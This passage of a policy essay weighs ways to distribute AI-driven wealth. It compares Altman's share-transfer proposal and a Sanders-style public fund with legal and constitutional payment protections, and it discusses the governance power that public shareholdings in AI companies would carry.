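Owned assets are safer than promises in this respect. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, and that every adult receive both cash and shares. Diamant (2026) recounts the proposal in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*. Sanders's estimate implies companies worth $14 trillion, and 2.5% of that would also be $350 billion a year. A later government could stop new transfers, but it would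 have to confiscate the shares that people already held. The plan's weakness is that people could sell their shares. Households that needed money for rent would soon have none left, and the rich would end up owning them again.

A legal entitlement avoids that problem, but a government can override it if the law protecting it is weak, as Alaskans found in 2017. Constitutional protection for the payment itself, and not only for the fund, would be much harder to override, but it would also make the payment harder to cut when the money was needed for something more urgent.

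The votes attached to shares could give the public more power than the payments would. Sanders's fund would hold half of each large AI company, enough to block many decisions, and that power would not depend on companies needing workers or the government needing taxes. But citizens could use it only indirectly, through commissioners chosen by the politicians they elect. If those elections stopped being fair, whoever controlled the commission would still have half the votes in every one of these companies.
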